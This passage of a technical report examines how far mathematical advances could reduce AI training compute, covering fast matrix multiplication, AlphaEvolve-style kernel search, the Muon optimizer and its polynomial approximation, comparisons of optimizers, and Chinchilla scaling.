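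Pass's algorithm has its own Lean proof, about 3,600 lines long, which the AI system Aristotle generated in a single run. The algorithm uses only rational numbers, so a computer can evaluate the identities without rounding.

### What the exponent is worth at training size

The ratio of n³ to n^(9/4) is n^(3/4), or about 1,450 for n = 16,384. A developer who could reduce the computation for matrix multiplication by that factor in practice would have an enormous advantage.

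However, the exponent leaves out the constant factor. Suppose the new method takes C × n^(9/4) operations. It takes fewer than n³ operations only if n is larger than C^(4/3). At n = 16,384, C must be below 1,450. If C is a million, the break-even point is n = 10⁸, and a single matrix of that size would fill 20 petabytes at two bytes per entry.

The actual constants are far worse than a million. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", as theorists also call the new 3-SAT algorithms. The smallest identity for which the proof guarantees an exponent below Strassen's 2.81 cuts each matrix into more than 10²⁰⁰ blocks per side. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another explicit version, so people are at least looking for usable forms of the result. No method with a small constant is known, though the theorem doesn't rule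 one out.

The lower bound also limits what an oracle could deliver. At n = 16,384, the manuscript's bound is about 1.5 billion multiplications (5.7n²), compared with 4.4 trillion for the schoolbook method, so an exact method can't reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of about 2,900. This isn't much of a constraint in practice, because developers now use thousands of times more multiplications than either this bound or the previously known bound of about 2.5n².

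Developers can also avoid the bound, since it applies only to methods that give the exact product of any two matrices. Training tolerates rounding, so developers use numbers with fewer bits, which makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations. They can also accept an approximate product, arrange for many entries to be zero and skip them, or redesign the network so that it needs fewer products. We can therefore infer little from the bound about how far the cost of training could fall.

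There has been similar progress this year on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform has been the standard method since the 1960s and takes about N log N steps for N samples. OpenAI improved on it very slightly in October. Then, on the same day as the matrix result, it proved that the number of steps required is N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. The steps counted are linear gates, each of which adds multiples of its inputs. For about a million samples, log₂ N is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the saving at that size is at most about 4.5-fold, ignoring constants and the o(1). This wouldn't speed up a standard Transformer, which doesn't use the Fourier transform.

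### Formulas for small matrices

A formula for small matrices has no hidden constant, because we can count its operations. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. For half a century, nobody found a general formula that used 48.

In 2022 DeepMind framed the search for such formulas as a game and trained a neural network, AlphaTensor, to play it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. AlphaTensor found a formula with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), found a formula with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve used general language models to rewrite a program that searches for formulas by gradient descent, changing its optimizer and loss function among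 other things, and the improved program found the formula. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes evolving the search procedure, rather than the mathematical object itself, as the key to the method.

The formula was easy to check. An outsider on a Lean community forum soon expanded it with an ordinary algebra program and confirmed that it gives the right product.

It is less clear that the formula is useful. Davis (2025) pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that it may require complex multiplications even when the matrices contain only real numbers. A complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the count for real matrices could be from 50 to 144. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed this objection later in 2025 with a 48-multiplication formula that needs no complex numbers. But the saving over Strassen is still only one multiplication in 49, or 2%. Applied recursively,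 the formula gives an exponent of 2.792. At n = 16,384 it would need 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method if both recursed down to single numbers, but practical programs stop after a level or two.

Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, XXᵀ, takes fewer operations than a general product. The transpose is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and the result is symmetric, so about half of its entries duplicate the others. Such products are common in statistics, and the optimizer Muon uses them in training. The usual recursive method cuts X into four blocks and needs four smaller XXᵀ products plus two general ones. If the general products use Strassen's method, the number of operations approaches 2/3 of that for a general product. In 2025 Rybin, Zhang and Luo published a scheme called RXTX, which they found with machine learning and combinatorial optimization. It cuts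 X into 16 blocks and needs eight smaller XXᵀ products plus 26 general ones. With Strassen's method, a general product takes 49 products of matrices with a quarter as many rows and columns. So if r is the number of operations as a fraction of that for a general product, then r = (8r + 26)/49. This gives r = 26/41, or about 0.634, which is 5% less than 2/3. On an ordinary processor, RXTX took about 9% less time than a standard library routine for matrices with 6,144 rows and columns.

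### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

DeepMind also used AlphaTensor to search for formulas that ran fast on particular chips. DeepMind reported that, on Nvidia's V100 and Google's second-generation TPU, these formulas multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual routines. So the savings can speed up multiplication on real hardware, but both chips date from 2017, and speedups are harder to get on more recent ones.

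One obstacle is memory traffic. Strassen's method uses seven block products instead of eight, but it needs 18 block additions, and on a chip each addition has to read two blocks from memory and write one back. A simple count of operations leaves out this traffic, and by that count the additions hardly matter and the method becomes faster when n is about 15. Consider a chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and moves 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, roughly like Nvidia's H100. At n = 16,384 with two-byte entries, leaving out one block product saves 1.1 milliseconds, but the 18 additions move about 7.2 gigabytes, which takes 2.4 milliseconds. Strassen's method is therefore slower at this size, and would break even only at about n = 36,000. A careful programmer can avoid part of this traffic by merging some of the additions into the products, but that takes extra work for a small gain.

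Another problem is that the special units in AI chips, which multiply and add in a single step, compute only standard matrix products. The extra additions in a formula that saves multiplications have to run on slower general-purpose units. Trading a multiplication for several additions therefore makes much less sense on these chips than it did on machines where multiplication was the slow part.

Clever formulas also lose accuracy, because they introduce numbers that later cancel. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and A₁₁ = 1, A₁₂ = 0, B₁₂ = 1.23 and B₂₂ = 1,000. The standard calculation gives 1 × 1.23 + 0 × 1,000 = 1.23. Strassen's formula first computes B₁₂ − B₂₂ = −998.77, which rounds to −999, and then adds 1,000 to get 1. The error is almost 20%. It would be negligible with 16 digits, but developers have moved training to formats with only two or three, where the same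 cancellation can cause large errors. Low precision is probably more useful to them than any such formula, and the two are hard to combine.

The hardware can also change. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for matrix multiplication, and that Google adopted the simplified circuit for an upcoming TPU. The change keeps the standard multiplication method but reduces the circuitry it needs.

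### Cutting a product into tiles

Most of the practical gains come from organizing the schoolbook method better. A chip's fast memory is too small to hold two large matrices, so the program that multiplies them (the kernel) divides the result into rectangular tiles and computes many tiles in parallel.

The size of the tiles affects both memory traffic and how much of the chip is in use. To compute one tile with T rows and T columns, the chip has to load T rows of the first matrix and T columns of the second, or 2Tn numbers. There are (n/T)² tiles, so the total is 2n³/T. Doubling T therefore halves the traffic if nothing is shared between tiles. But large tiles may not fit in fast memory, and they can leave parts of the chip idle. For example, with n = 16,384 and T = 256 there are 4,096 tiles. A chip with 132 processors finishes 4,092 of them in 31 rounds and needs another round for the last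 four, leaving 128 processors idle.

The best configuration depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), about Meta's use of AMD chips, explains that engineers used to time many configurations in advance and store the fastest ones in a table. This stopped working for Meta's recommendation models, which use thousands of different shapes. Meta's replacement, Origami, predicts the running time from a formula and picks a configuration within microseconds. Part of the formula counts the matrix instructions a tile needs, rounding up in each direction. For example, if an instruction handles a 16-by-16 piece, a tile with 128 rows needs eight instructions from top to bottom, and a tile with 130 rows needs nine.

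Given such a formula and the matrix shapes, an oracle could find the tile sizes that minimize the predicted time. Those tile sizes might not be the fastest in practice, because formulas leave out some of what affects the running time. The alternative is to run the kernel and time it.

### How AlphaEvolve found a faster kernel

AlphaEvolve relies on measurement. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, describe the procedure:

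1. An engineer supplies a working program, a description of the problem, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that scores candidate programs.
2. Gemini models rewrite parts of the program. A small, fast model produces many ideas and a larger one produces fewer, better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
4. A selection procedure decides which versions to keep and which to use as starting points for the next round.

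The selection step keeps more than the current leader. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to encryption code, describes how the system can maintain separate populations of programs ("islands") or favour programs that differ in length and complexity. This keeps the search from getting stuck on variations of a single idea. The system discards programs that give wrong results, however fast they are.

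AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses tile sizes for the Gemini kernel. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, it had no information about the hardware and used only measured running times. The rule it found made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind says such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

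An oracle couldn't do this alone, because it has no access to a chip. But only step 2 requires intelligence, and the Gemini models there only answer questions. A user could ask an oracle for a better tiling rule, time it on a chip, report the result and ask again. Davis notes that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, and a short script could easily ask thousands of questions. A limit on the number of questions would be a bigger obstacle than a ban on running code.

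### Why a 23% speedup saved only 1%

The two figures together reveal how much of the training time the kernel took up. Call its share f. A program that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of the old time, which is a saving of 18.7%. Since this reduced total training time by 1%,

0.187 × f = 0.01,

and f is about 5.3%. If Google DeepMind meant that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is 4.3%. Either way it is about 5%.

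An infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have saved about 5% of training time, which would have increased effective compute by a factor of about 1.05. AlphaEvolve's improvement increased it by a factor of 1.01. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

Matrix multiplication as a whole takes far more than 5% of training, so the kernel AlphaEvolve sped up must have been one of several. If AlphaEvolve had made everything in the training run 23% faster, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 1.23. Such gains can't be repeated for long, because a kernel that already uses 70% of the chip's peak speed can get at most 1.43 times faster. Algorithmic progress is estimated to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of at least 3 every year, and kernel work can supply only a small part of that.

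On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 1% gain is like adding another 1,000 chips. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it made one implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel for another part of the Transformer, up to 32.5% faster. Davis, who is sceptical about the mathematical results, found these practical ones impressive, though Google had published too little detail for a proper assessment.

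### Later kernel results

Other developers have since reported similar gains, some much larger for individual kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025), from Meta, reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads. In one case the system merged a matrix product with the normalization step that follows it, so that intermediate results stayed in the chip's fast memory. An expert might well think of merging them, but finding tile sizes that make it work for many matrix shapes takes a lot of trial and error. The system reduced development time from weeks to hours.

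Gains tend to be smaller where engineers have already optimized the code. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project to train DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips, cut the time of a common matrix multiplication kernel by 6.55% through better tiling alone. *CAKE* (2026) used AI agents to evolve a kernel for small matrix products on Nvidia's B200. The kernel ran 1.27 times as fast as the baseline on average over four matrix shapes, but was 6% slower on one of them. A second round of search turned that slowdown into a 2% gain and raised the average to 1.33.

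These percentages are hard to compare because each depends on how good the old kernel was. None is a saving in total training time either. If a kernel takes 5% of a run, making it twice as fast saves 2.5% of the run. The shorter development time may matter more. Every new chip needs new kernels, and a company that can produce them in hours can start using the chip sooner, or buy from a second supplier without waiting for its engineers to rewrite its kernels.

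The methods have also spread beyond Google. *Waypoint* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to find quick rules for choosing tiles on ordinary processors. It scored the candidate rules against the choices an analytical model rated best, which avoided timing every candidate on a machine. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. A developer who wants better kernels can start this kind of search with models that anyone can download, without an especially capable oracle.

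## Optimizers derived from mathematical problems

A better optimizer lets a model reach the same loss in fewer training steps, whereas a faster kernel shortens each step. The mathematics behind an optimizer may have nothing to do with AI. For example, someone might ask an oracle which five odd polynomials of degree 5, applied one after another, bring every number between 0.001 and 1 as close as possible to 1. (An odd polynomial has only odd powers, such as x, x³ and x⁵.) The answer is part of Muon, an optimizer that developers have used to train models with up to a trillion weights. Estimates of the compute Muon saves range from almost nothing to half, and very little of the saving depends on how well one solves the polynomial problem.

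### From gradient descent to AdamW

Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in one direction than in another. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1, and its loss is 50a² + ½b². The gradient is 100a for the first weight and b for the second. With any step size above 0.02, a overshoots zero by more at each step and training diverges. With a step size of 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall below 0.01.

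Preconditioning fixes this by rescaling the gradient before the step. If we divide the first entry by 100, a step size of 1 takes both weights to zero in one update. In a real model nobody knows the right divisors in advance, so the optimizer has to estimate them during training.

AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models for most of the past decade, estimates one divisor per weight. It keeps a running average of the weight's gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its rule is

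new weight = old weight − step size × (m/√v + λ × old weight).

A weight whose gradient stays at 100 and a weight whose gradient stays at 0.01 both have m/√v = 1, so they move at the same speed. The last term, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and λ is often 0.1.

Separate divisors don't help if the steep direction runs diagonally. The loss 25(a + b)² + ¼(a − b)² has the same shape as the one above, turned by 45 degrees. Both weights now have the same curvature, so AdamW gives them similar divisors and the problem remains. A full solution would keep a table of how each weight's gradient varies with every other weight's. For a layer with 16,384 rows and columns, which has 268 million weights, the table would have about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries.

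Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, uses only two much smaller tables, one for the rows of the layer and one for its columns. SOAP, a later refinement, uses those tables to rotate the gradient into directions that are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the result back. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that both use significantly more memory than AdamW.

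### How Muon works

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, keeps no such tables. It works on the momentum matrix M, a running average of a layer's gradients. Any matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, and the stretch factors are its singular values. In the factorization M = UΣVᵀ, U and V contain the directions and Σ contains the singular values. In training, a few singular values are usually much larger than the rest, so an ordinary step mostly follows the corresponding directions.

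Muon sets every singular value of M = UΣVᵀ to 1 and moves the weights along −UVᵀ. If M is square, UVᵀ is the nearest orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects without stretching. If M is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.1, an ordinary step goes 30 times as far in the first direction as in the second, whereas Muon goes equally far in both. Shampoo without its running averages takes the same step as Muon, because its two preconditioning matrices each contribute a factor of Σ^(−1/2), and together these cancel Σ.

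Computing U, Σ and V directly is too slow on AI chips, so Muon uses only matrix products:

1. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Call the result X.
2. Replace X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.
3. Repeat the replacement until it has happened five times, then use X as the direction of the step.

Since (XXᵀ)X = UΣ³Vᵀ, each replacement leaves the directions alone and applies the polynomial

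p(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

to every singular value separately. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, give these coefficients, which Jordan found by a heuristic numerical search. PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, includes Muon with the same three numbers as its defaults. Its documentation recommends AdamW for everything that isn't a hidden-layer matrix, such as the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers.

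A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one application, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71, never settling at 1. Jordan accepted this because it allows a steep slope near zero, where p multiplies values by almost 3.4445. The classical alternative, the degree-5 Newton–Schulz polynomial (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵)/8, converges to 1 but multiplies small values by only 1.875. The table compares five steps of each with five steps of Polar Express, the newer method by Amsel and colleagues, without its safeguards against rounding error.

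| Singular value at the start | Newton–Schulz | Jordan's polynomial | Polar Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Rough accuracy is enough because the aim is to stop a few directions from dominating. Five steps of Jordan's polynomial reduce the ratio between singular values of 0.1 and 0.001 from 100 to 1.5. According to a comment in the copy of Muon included in NequIP, a software package for simulating atoms, the values end up at roughly 0.5 to 1.5, which doesn't hurt the model at all.

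The extra arithmetic is small in principle. One application takes three matrix products, or 6n³ FLOP for an n-by-n layer, so five take 30n³. The rest of the training step takes 6n² FLOP per token. With a batch of B tokens, the overhead is 5n/B, which is 0.5% for n = 16,384 and B = 16 million. The faster formulas for XXᵀ from the previous section could save only part of that 0.5%.

### The problem inside Muon

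Without the neural network, this is a problem in approximation theory. The sign function is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. We want an odd polynomial that is as close to it as possible for all x between a small number ℓ and 1. Evaluating the polynomial on a matrix should take little compute, so we build it by composing low-degree polynomials. Composing five polynomials of degree 5 gives one of degree 3,125 that takes only 15 matrix products to evaluate.

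This problem is much older than machine learning. In the 1850s Pafnuty Chebyshev studied how to find the polynomial that approximates a function with the smallest possible maximum error on an interval. His student Yegor Zolotarev solved the problem for the sign function in 1877, using ratios of polynomials. Around 1970 several numerical analysts published the Newton–Schulz family, which is accurate near 1 but converges slowly elsewhere. In 2016 Nakatsukasa and Freund used Zolotarev's formulas to compute UVᵀ, adapting the ratio at each step to the interval that then contained the singular values. But ratios require operations that are slow on AI chips. In 2022 cryptographers who needed to compare encrypted numbers developed a method that uses chains of polynomials, working independently of the numerical analysts.

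Polar Express applies the 2016 idea to polynomials. Amsel and colleagues proved that one can choose the links greedily:

1. Find the odd polynomial of the permitted degree that brings the interval from ℓ to 1 as close to 1 as possible.
2. Work out the new, narrower interval that the values now occupy.
3. Find the best polynomial for that interval, and continue.

The theorem guarantees that no other chain with the same degrees and number of links has a smaller worst-case error. This is surprising because a short-sighted first choice could easily make the later ones worse. Developers can compute the coefficients once, store them and use them for every layer.

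An oracle limited to pure mathematics could have answered this question, and a reviewer who looked up the topic would find 150 years of respectable literature on it.

### What a perfect answer would add

When Amsel and colleagues trained a model with 774 million weights on 10 billion tokens, they got a final loss of 2.913 with Polar Express and 2.921 with Jordan's polynomial. On a model with 124 million weights, two or three steps of Polar Express gave a worse loss than five or six. Further steps gave no improvement, and neither did the exact UVᵀ, so a perfect solution to the approximation problem would not have helped there.

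Computing UVᵀ more accurately may help larger models, but only slightly. They might need more accuracy because their gradients have more tiny singular values. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked these values in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion weights. In most layers they shrank only mildly as the models grew, roughly as the fourth root of model size, so Jordan's polynomial should remain accurate enough in those layers at much larger scales. In a model with 30 billion weights, Khona's team found a slightly lower loss with the exact UVᵀ than with the polynomial.

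The target, UVᵀ, may also matter less than it seems. Muon is usually justified on the grounds that UVᵀ is the best direction for reducing the loss if the update may not stretch any input by more than a fixed amount. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) replaced the singular values with random numbers and called the result Kaon. It closely matched Muon on small GPT-2-style models. They also tested updates that give the weakest directions the largest steps, and these did about as well. If this holds for larger models, Muon's success does not depend on solving the nineteenth-century problem accurately, even though that problem was a good way to find Muon.

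This somewhat weakens the case against a mathematics oracle. The useful step was guessing that evening out singular values would speed up training, and it took experiments to test this. An oracle could suggest such guesses, but a proof about polynomials wouldn't show that they are true.

### How much compute Muon saves

Muon's first results came from small models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, adapted it for large ones. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay and adjusted the size of the update for each matrix. In Moonshot's scaling experiments, Muon was twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. The company then used Muon to train Moonlight, which has 16 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

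A controlled comparison found much smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They used one to eight times as much data as the Chinchilla ratio, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. They tuned each optimizer's settings, such as step size, weight decay and batch size, one at a time, and repeated this until no change improved the results. To measure each optimizer's speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

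No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from Muon and similar methods shrank from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest, where these methods no longer improved scores on standard tests. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights.

They blame poor baselines for many of the larger claims. Changing only the step size in a widely copied training recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. Comparing a carefully tuned new optimizer with that recipe can therefore show a twofold speedup that has nothing to do with the new method. They also fault Moonshot for testing only one ratio of data to model size and for comparing models partway through training, when the ranking can still change.

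Developers adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and notes that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. This is good evidence that Muon is worth using at scale, but weaker evidence about the size of the gain, since companies rarely train a trillion-weight model twice to compare optimizers.

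### Tests from 2026

The training recipe may partly explain why the advantage shrinks. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaces weight decay with a method called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. On models with up to 1.2 billion weights, Muon was 20–30% faster with Hyperball than with weight decay.

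*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) found that Muon's relative compute saving over AdamW did not shrink with scale within the range tested. It fitted the formula loss = A × compute^(−α) to each optimizer's best runs. The exponent α was about 0.05 for all of them, so Muon lowered only A. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as a modified version of Muon.

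The small exponent helps explain why the estimates disagree so much. A 1.55-fold compute saving corresponds to a loss only 2.2% lower at equal compute. If poor tuning raised AdamW's loss by 0.02, Muon would appear to save 16% more compute than it really does. By the same formula, the drop in loss from 2.921 to 2.913 with Polar Express corresponds to a compute saving of about 5–6%, but this estimate is rough because the formula comes from different models.

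Khona and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, ran much larger tests. They trained their biggest model, which had 72 billion weights and used 8 billion per token, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with twice the batch size, but the test scores were mixed. Muon averaged 63.5 on coding against 59.0 for AdamW, and 80.8 on mathematics against 84.0. They chose Muon's step size by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, which is less reliable than tuning each optimizer separately.

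The ability to use larger batches may be the more valuable result. In these experiments Muon and SOAP kept working with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. With a fixed amount of data, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, and a developer can spread each step over more chips. A company with enough chips could therefore finish training sooner, although larger batches don't reduce the total FLOP.

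Other tests count the time Muon's own calculations take. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) trained small models from identical starting weights. Muon won every comparison at equal data, but AdamW won on language at equal time, because the reference version of Muon took more than half the training time. The overhead can be even larger on a big cluster, where many chips may repeat the same calculation. *Dion* (2025) estimated that for a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, the existing distributed version of Muon would add 278 days to training, although the theoretical overhead is 0.5%. Nvidia's version avoids the repeated calculation by assigning whole layers to individual chips.

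It's also unclear whether Muon's advantage lasts through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reach this point at a lower ratio of data to weights. But *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that a model with 1.2 billion weights, trained at eight times the Chinchilla ratio of data to weights, solved 33.8% of a set of school mathematics problems with Muon throughout, compared with 27.8% with AdamW throughout.

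A 1.1- to 2-fold saving is large for a single idea, and even the low end would be valuable to a company that spends a billion dollars on training. But even at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, a twofold gain equals less than eight months of progress, and a 10% gain about one month.

### Optimizers found by search

An optimizer can also be found without posing a mathematical problem, by trying many programs and keeping the best. Google researchers found Lion this way in 2023, using an evolutionary search. Lion averages the gradients, as AdamW does, but keeps only the sign of each entry, so every weight moves by the same amount. (Muon does something similar to the singular values.) Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it doesn't store an average of squared gradients. The original paper reported that Lion beat Adam on many tasks, but in the comparison by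 Wen and colleagues it was at best about as fast as AdamW, and it fell further behind as models grew.

A better check on such claims is a contest in which other people try to beat the reported results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Someone who tuned AdamW better could take the record from Muon, so Muon's supporters can't benefit from a weak baseline for long. Jordan, who started the contest, says "I only trust speedruns", according to a blog post by varunneal about improvements to Muon.

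AI agents have now entered a version of this contest that is scored by step count and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The best result reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

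That is an improvement of 2%, on a model with 124 million weights. The contest ignores the time each step takes, so the saving in compute could be smaller. The agents were good at tuning and at combining published methods, but they often failed to notice new human records unless somebody restarted them. In one round they had to show that each idea was new, and none of those ideas improved on the baseline. Later models may well do better, but the experiment suggests that AI systems at the time sped up optimizer research mainly by running experiments, which an oracle can't do by itself.

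### Convergence theorems and lower bounds

A developer might hope to avoid some of these experiments by asking for a proof that an optimizer works. Shumaylov and colleagues prove a typical theorem, which states that after K steps the smallest squared gradient so far is at most a constant divided by K. The proof assumes that the optimizer uses the exact gradient and that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

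Neural networks violate both assumptions. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. The other assumption can fail even in a tiny network. If the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the slope with respect to w₁ changes at a rate of 2w₂², which has no upper limit. The conclusion is also weak, since a small gradient may mean training has stalled at a high loss. Shumaylov and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for Kaon, the optimizer with random singular values, and describe such results as a sanity check. These proofs don't show which of two optimizers will train a better model.

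Theorems can also show that some improvements are impossible. The best-known examples concern convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped with no false minima. Let κ be the steepest curvature divided by the flattest, which is 100 in the two-weight example. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, while Yurii Nesterov's 1983 accelerated method needs a number proportional to √κ. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that in the worst case, no method whose only information about the loss comes from gradients can improve on √κ by more than a constant factor, provided there are many more weights than steps. An oracle asked for a faster gradient method for all such problems could therefore improve only the constant. Noise also imposes a limit, since in the worst case halving the remaining error takes about four times as many examples.

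We probably can't learn much from these bounds about how far optimizers for language models can improve. The bounds describe the hardest functions in a class, and a real training loss has structure that an optimizer can exploit. For smooth functions that need not be convex, no gradient method beats plain gradient descent by more than a constant factor in the worst case at finding a point with a small gradient. Yet AdamW and Muon train language models far faster than plain gradient descent. An oracle could therefore find a large improvement without contradicting any of these theorems.

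### Trial runs at scale

For now, the only way to find out whether a new optimizer works on large models is to train large models with it. Khona and colleagues trained models with SOAP, whose standard version saves time by updating its rotation only every ten steps or so, and leaves the current gradient out of that update. This caused temporary oscillations when training a model with 621 million weights, but made training diverge on a model with 8 billion. Updating the rotation at every step and including the current gradient fixed the problem.

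Muon also doesn't suit every kind of layer. Khona's team found that using it on the small convolution filters in Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer's attention layers, reduced accuracy and sometimes caused numerical overflow, so they went back to AdamW for those filters. An oracle might have predicted some of these failures from a full description of the model and hardware, but a developer would still have wanted a trial run before risking months of training on its answer.

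## Learning theory that tells developers how to spend compute

Before a large training run, a developer has to decide how many weights the model will have, how much text to train it on, how large the optimizer's steps will be and when to stop. Bad choices can waste more compute than a better optimizer saves. With a complete theory of learning, developers could calculate these numbers in advance, but for now they get most of them by training small models and extrapolating. The main exception is a rule for step sizes that two researchers derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

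### The best split between model size and data

A budget of C FLOP can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. A rule of thumb is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, so doubling N means halving D if C is fixed.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

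L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since no model can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little text.

To find the best split, we replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the second term by as much as the 1% cut in text raises the third. Solving for N gives

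N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)),

and D is C/(6N). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as √C, so a budget 100 times larger calls for ten times the weights and ten times the text.

The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped too early. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team used 20 for its own model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again, giving E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

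With the corrected constants and a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives 72 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per weight.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had used that much compute to train Gopher, a 2021 model with 280 billion weights, on only 300 billion tokens, about one per weight. This was normal at the time. In an influential 2020 study, OpenAI researchers had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

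Hoffmann's team traced part of this error to the schedule for lowering the step size during training. The 2020 study used the same schedule for runs of every length. Partway through a long schedule, the step size is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end at that point. Developers therefore have to choose the length of a run before starting it. In the 2022 experiments, a schedule more than 25% longer than the actual run noticeably raised the final loss.

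DeepMind then used the same amount of compute as it had for Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and because it was smaller, it needed only about a quarter as much compute to run.

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Although this difference is small, a model with the best split could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. That saving matches the most favourable estimates for Muon and requires no new algorithm. The test scores may overstate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of the older Adam and kept a more precise copy of its weights. Hoffmann's team found that these changes also helped smaller models.

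A developer can make this gain only once. The loss hardly changes near the best split between model size and training text. By the same formula, a model twice the best size, trained on half the text, wastes only about 16% of the compute.

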